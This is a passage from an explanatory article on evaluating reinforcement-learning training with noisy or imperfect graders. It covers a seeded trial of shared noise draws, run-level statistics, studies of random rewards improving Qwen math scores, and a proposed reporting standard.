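It is tempting to skip all these runs and test something cheaper, such as the noise in one update. Sakib measured both. With a shared noise draw for all eight responses in a group, gradient variance fell at every saved version of the policy that he tested. He also trained policies with shared and separate draws, using three seeds for each design, and fixed the criteria for success before starting all but one of the 14 runs. (The exception was a pilot, which he disclosed.)

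The main criterion used true success averaged over six checks during training. Sharing had to raise this average by at least 0.03, and the difference had to be positive for every seed:

| | Tool faults | Wrongful rejections by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in gradient variance | 40–63% | 21–30% |
| Difference in average success, by seed | +0.054, −0.002, +0.059 | +0.001, +0.020, −0.013 |
| Mean difference (95% interval) | +0.037 (−0.004 to +0.078) | +0.003 (−0.029 to +0.033) |
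| Criterion | Missed | Missed |

The tool-fault seed with a difference of −0.002 came from one of the two runs in which Sakib had measured gradient variance. The variance was lower throughout that run, but the policy learned no faster than its counterpart with separate draws. Both intervals allow for some benefit, so the trial leaves open whether sharing helps, though a developer who had looked only at the gradients would have had no reason to doubt that it does.

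The clean-reward runs help explain the result for wrongful rejections. Two policies trained without noise had an average success of 0.878, compared with 0.864 for shared draws and 0.862 for separate draws. The rejections lowered success so little that even eliminating them might not have raised it by 0.03. This estimate is rough because there were only two clean runs and Sakib did not train all the policies on the same hardware. When he repeated one of the runs on a different type of accelerator, its average success was 0.902 instead of 0.852, a larger change than either design effect in the table.

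The same trial shows why the unit of analysis has to be the run rather than the episode. At the end of training under tool faults, policies with shared draws succeeded in 66.8% of test episodes and the others in 61.8%. Each policy attempted 800 episodes, or 2,400 per design. If these episodes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, and the gap would be more than three standard errors. But the differences for the three seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points, and a t-test on them gives a p-value of 0.20.

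Sakib avoided this mistake by never pooling episodes. He calculated his intervals by resampling the seeds in pairs and keeping all the attempts at a task together. Each pair had one run from each design, with the same training tasks in the same order. The same method works for graders.

### When random rewards improve the score

A new grader can also look good because almost any reward would have raised the score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin toss, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, the rewards that ignored correctness changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

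Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which is one of several competing explanations. If the rule stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has grown by 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points, while one with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. Random updates would then favour whatever the model already tends to do. This Qwen model often writes Python code while it reasons, although it can't run the code, and its answers are right much more often when they include code. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 95%. Without clipping, whether scores rose or fell varied by chance between seeds.

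Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything, although it makes the model's outputs less varied. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems that the Qwen model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

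Memorised problems can't explain all of the effect, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also trained two versions of an OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, while the later version gained 4.5. The number of wrong answers that received a reward was the same for both, so that number alone probably can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had abilities it rarely used, and that almost any training on the task could bring them out. They haven't shown how this happens.

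Their results also show that a single random-reward run can be misleading. In the group with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run went from 13.5% to 80%. In another experiment, the average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of the eight runs. If half of all runs make such a jump, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of the runs in a three-seed control will. The random-reward control therefore needs at least as many seeds as each grader under test.

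For a fair comparison, the untrained model also needs a good prompt. When Shao and colleagues made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model with a good standard prompt, such as one with a few worked examples.

### What a published comparison should report

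Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard for studies of imperfect graders. The following list combines their main items with the statistical advice above:

- **Grader:** the model and version, the instructions, the scale, the number of grades, and the treatment of unusable outputs. Its reliability within prompts and its error rates should come from the policy's own responses, at both the start and the end of training.
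- **Trusted grader:** its identity, any relation to the training grader, and the number of responses per check. Readers need the trusted reward plotted beside the observed reward.
- **Budget:** the number of prompts, responses, grades and steps, the total cost for each grader, and the search for a learning rate.
- **Runs:** the final trusted score of every run, including failed ones, with its seed and hardware. If the paper also gives the best checkpoint, it should say how the researchers chose it.
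- **Stability:** the spread, the average of the worst outcomes, the largest fall and the number of collapses, with intervals calculated by resampling whole runs. The definition of a collapse should date from before training.
- **Controls:** the untrained model with a good prompt, the random reward, and a clean reward where one exists.
- **Models and tests:** results on more than one model family, and on problems newer than the models. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and several of the central results rest on one seed.
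- **Plan:** the main comparison and the criterion for success, with the date on which the researchers fixed them and any later changes.
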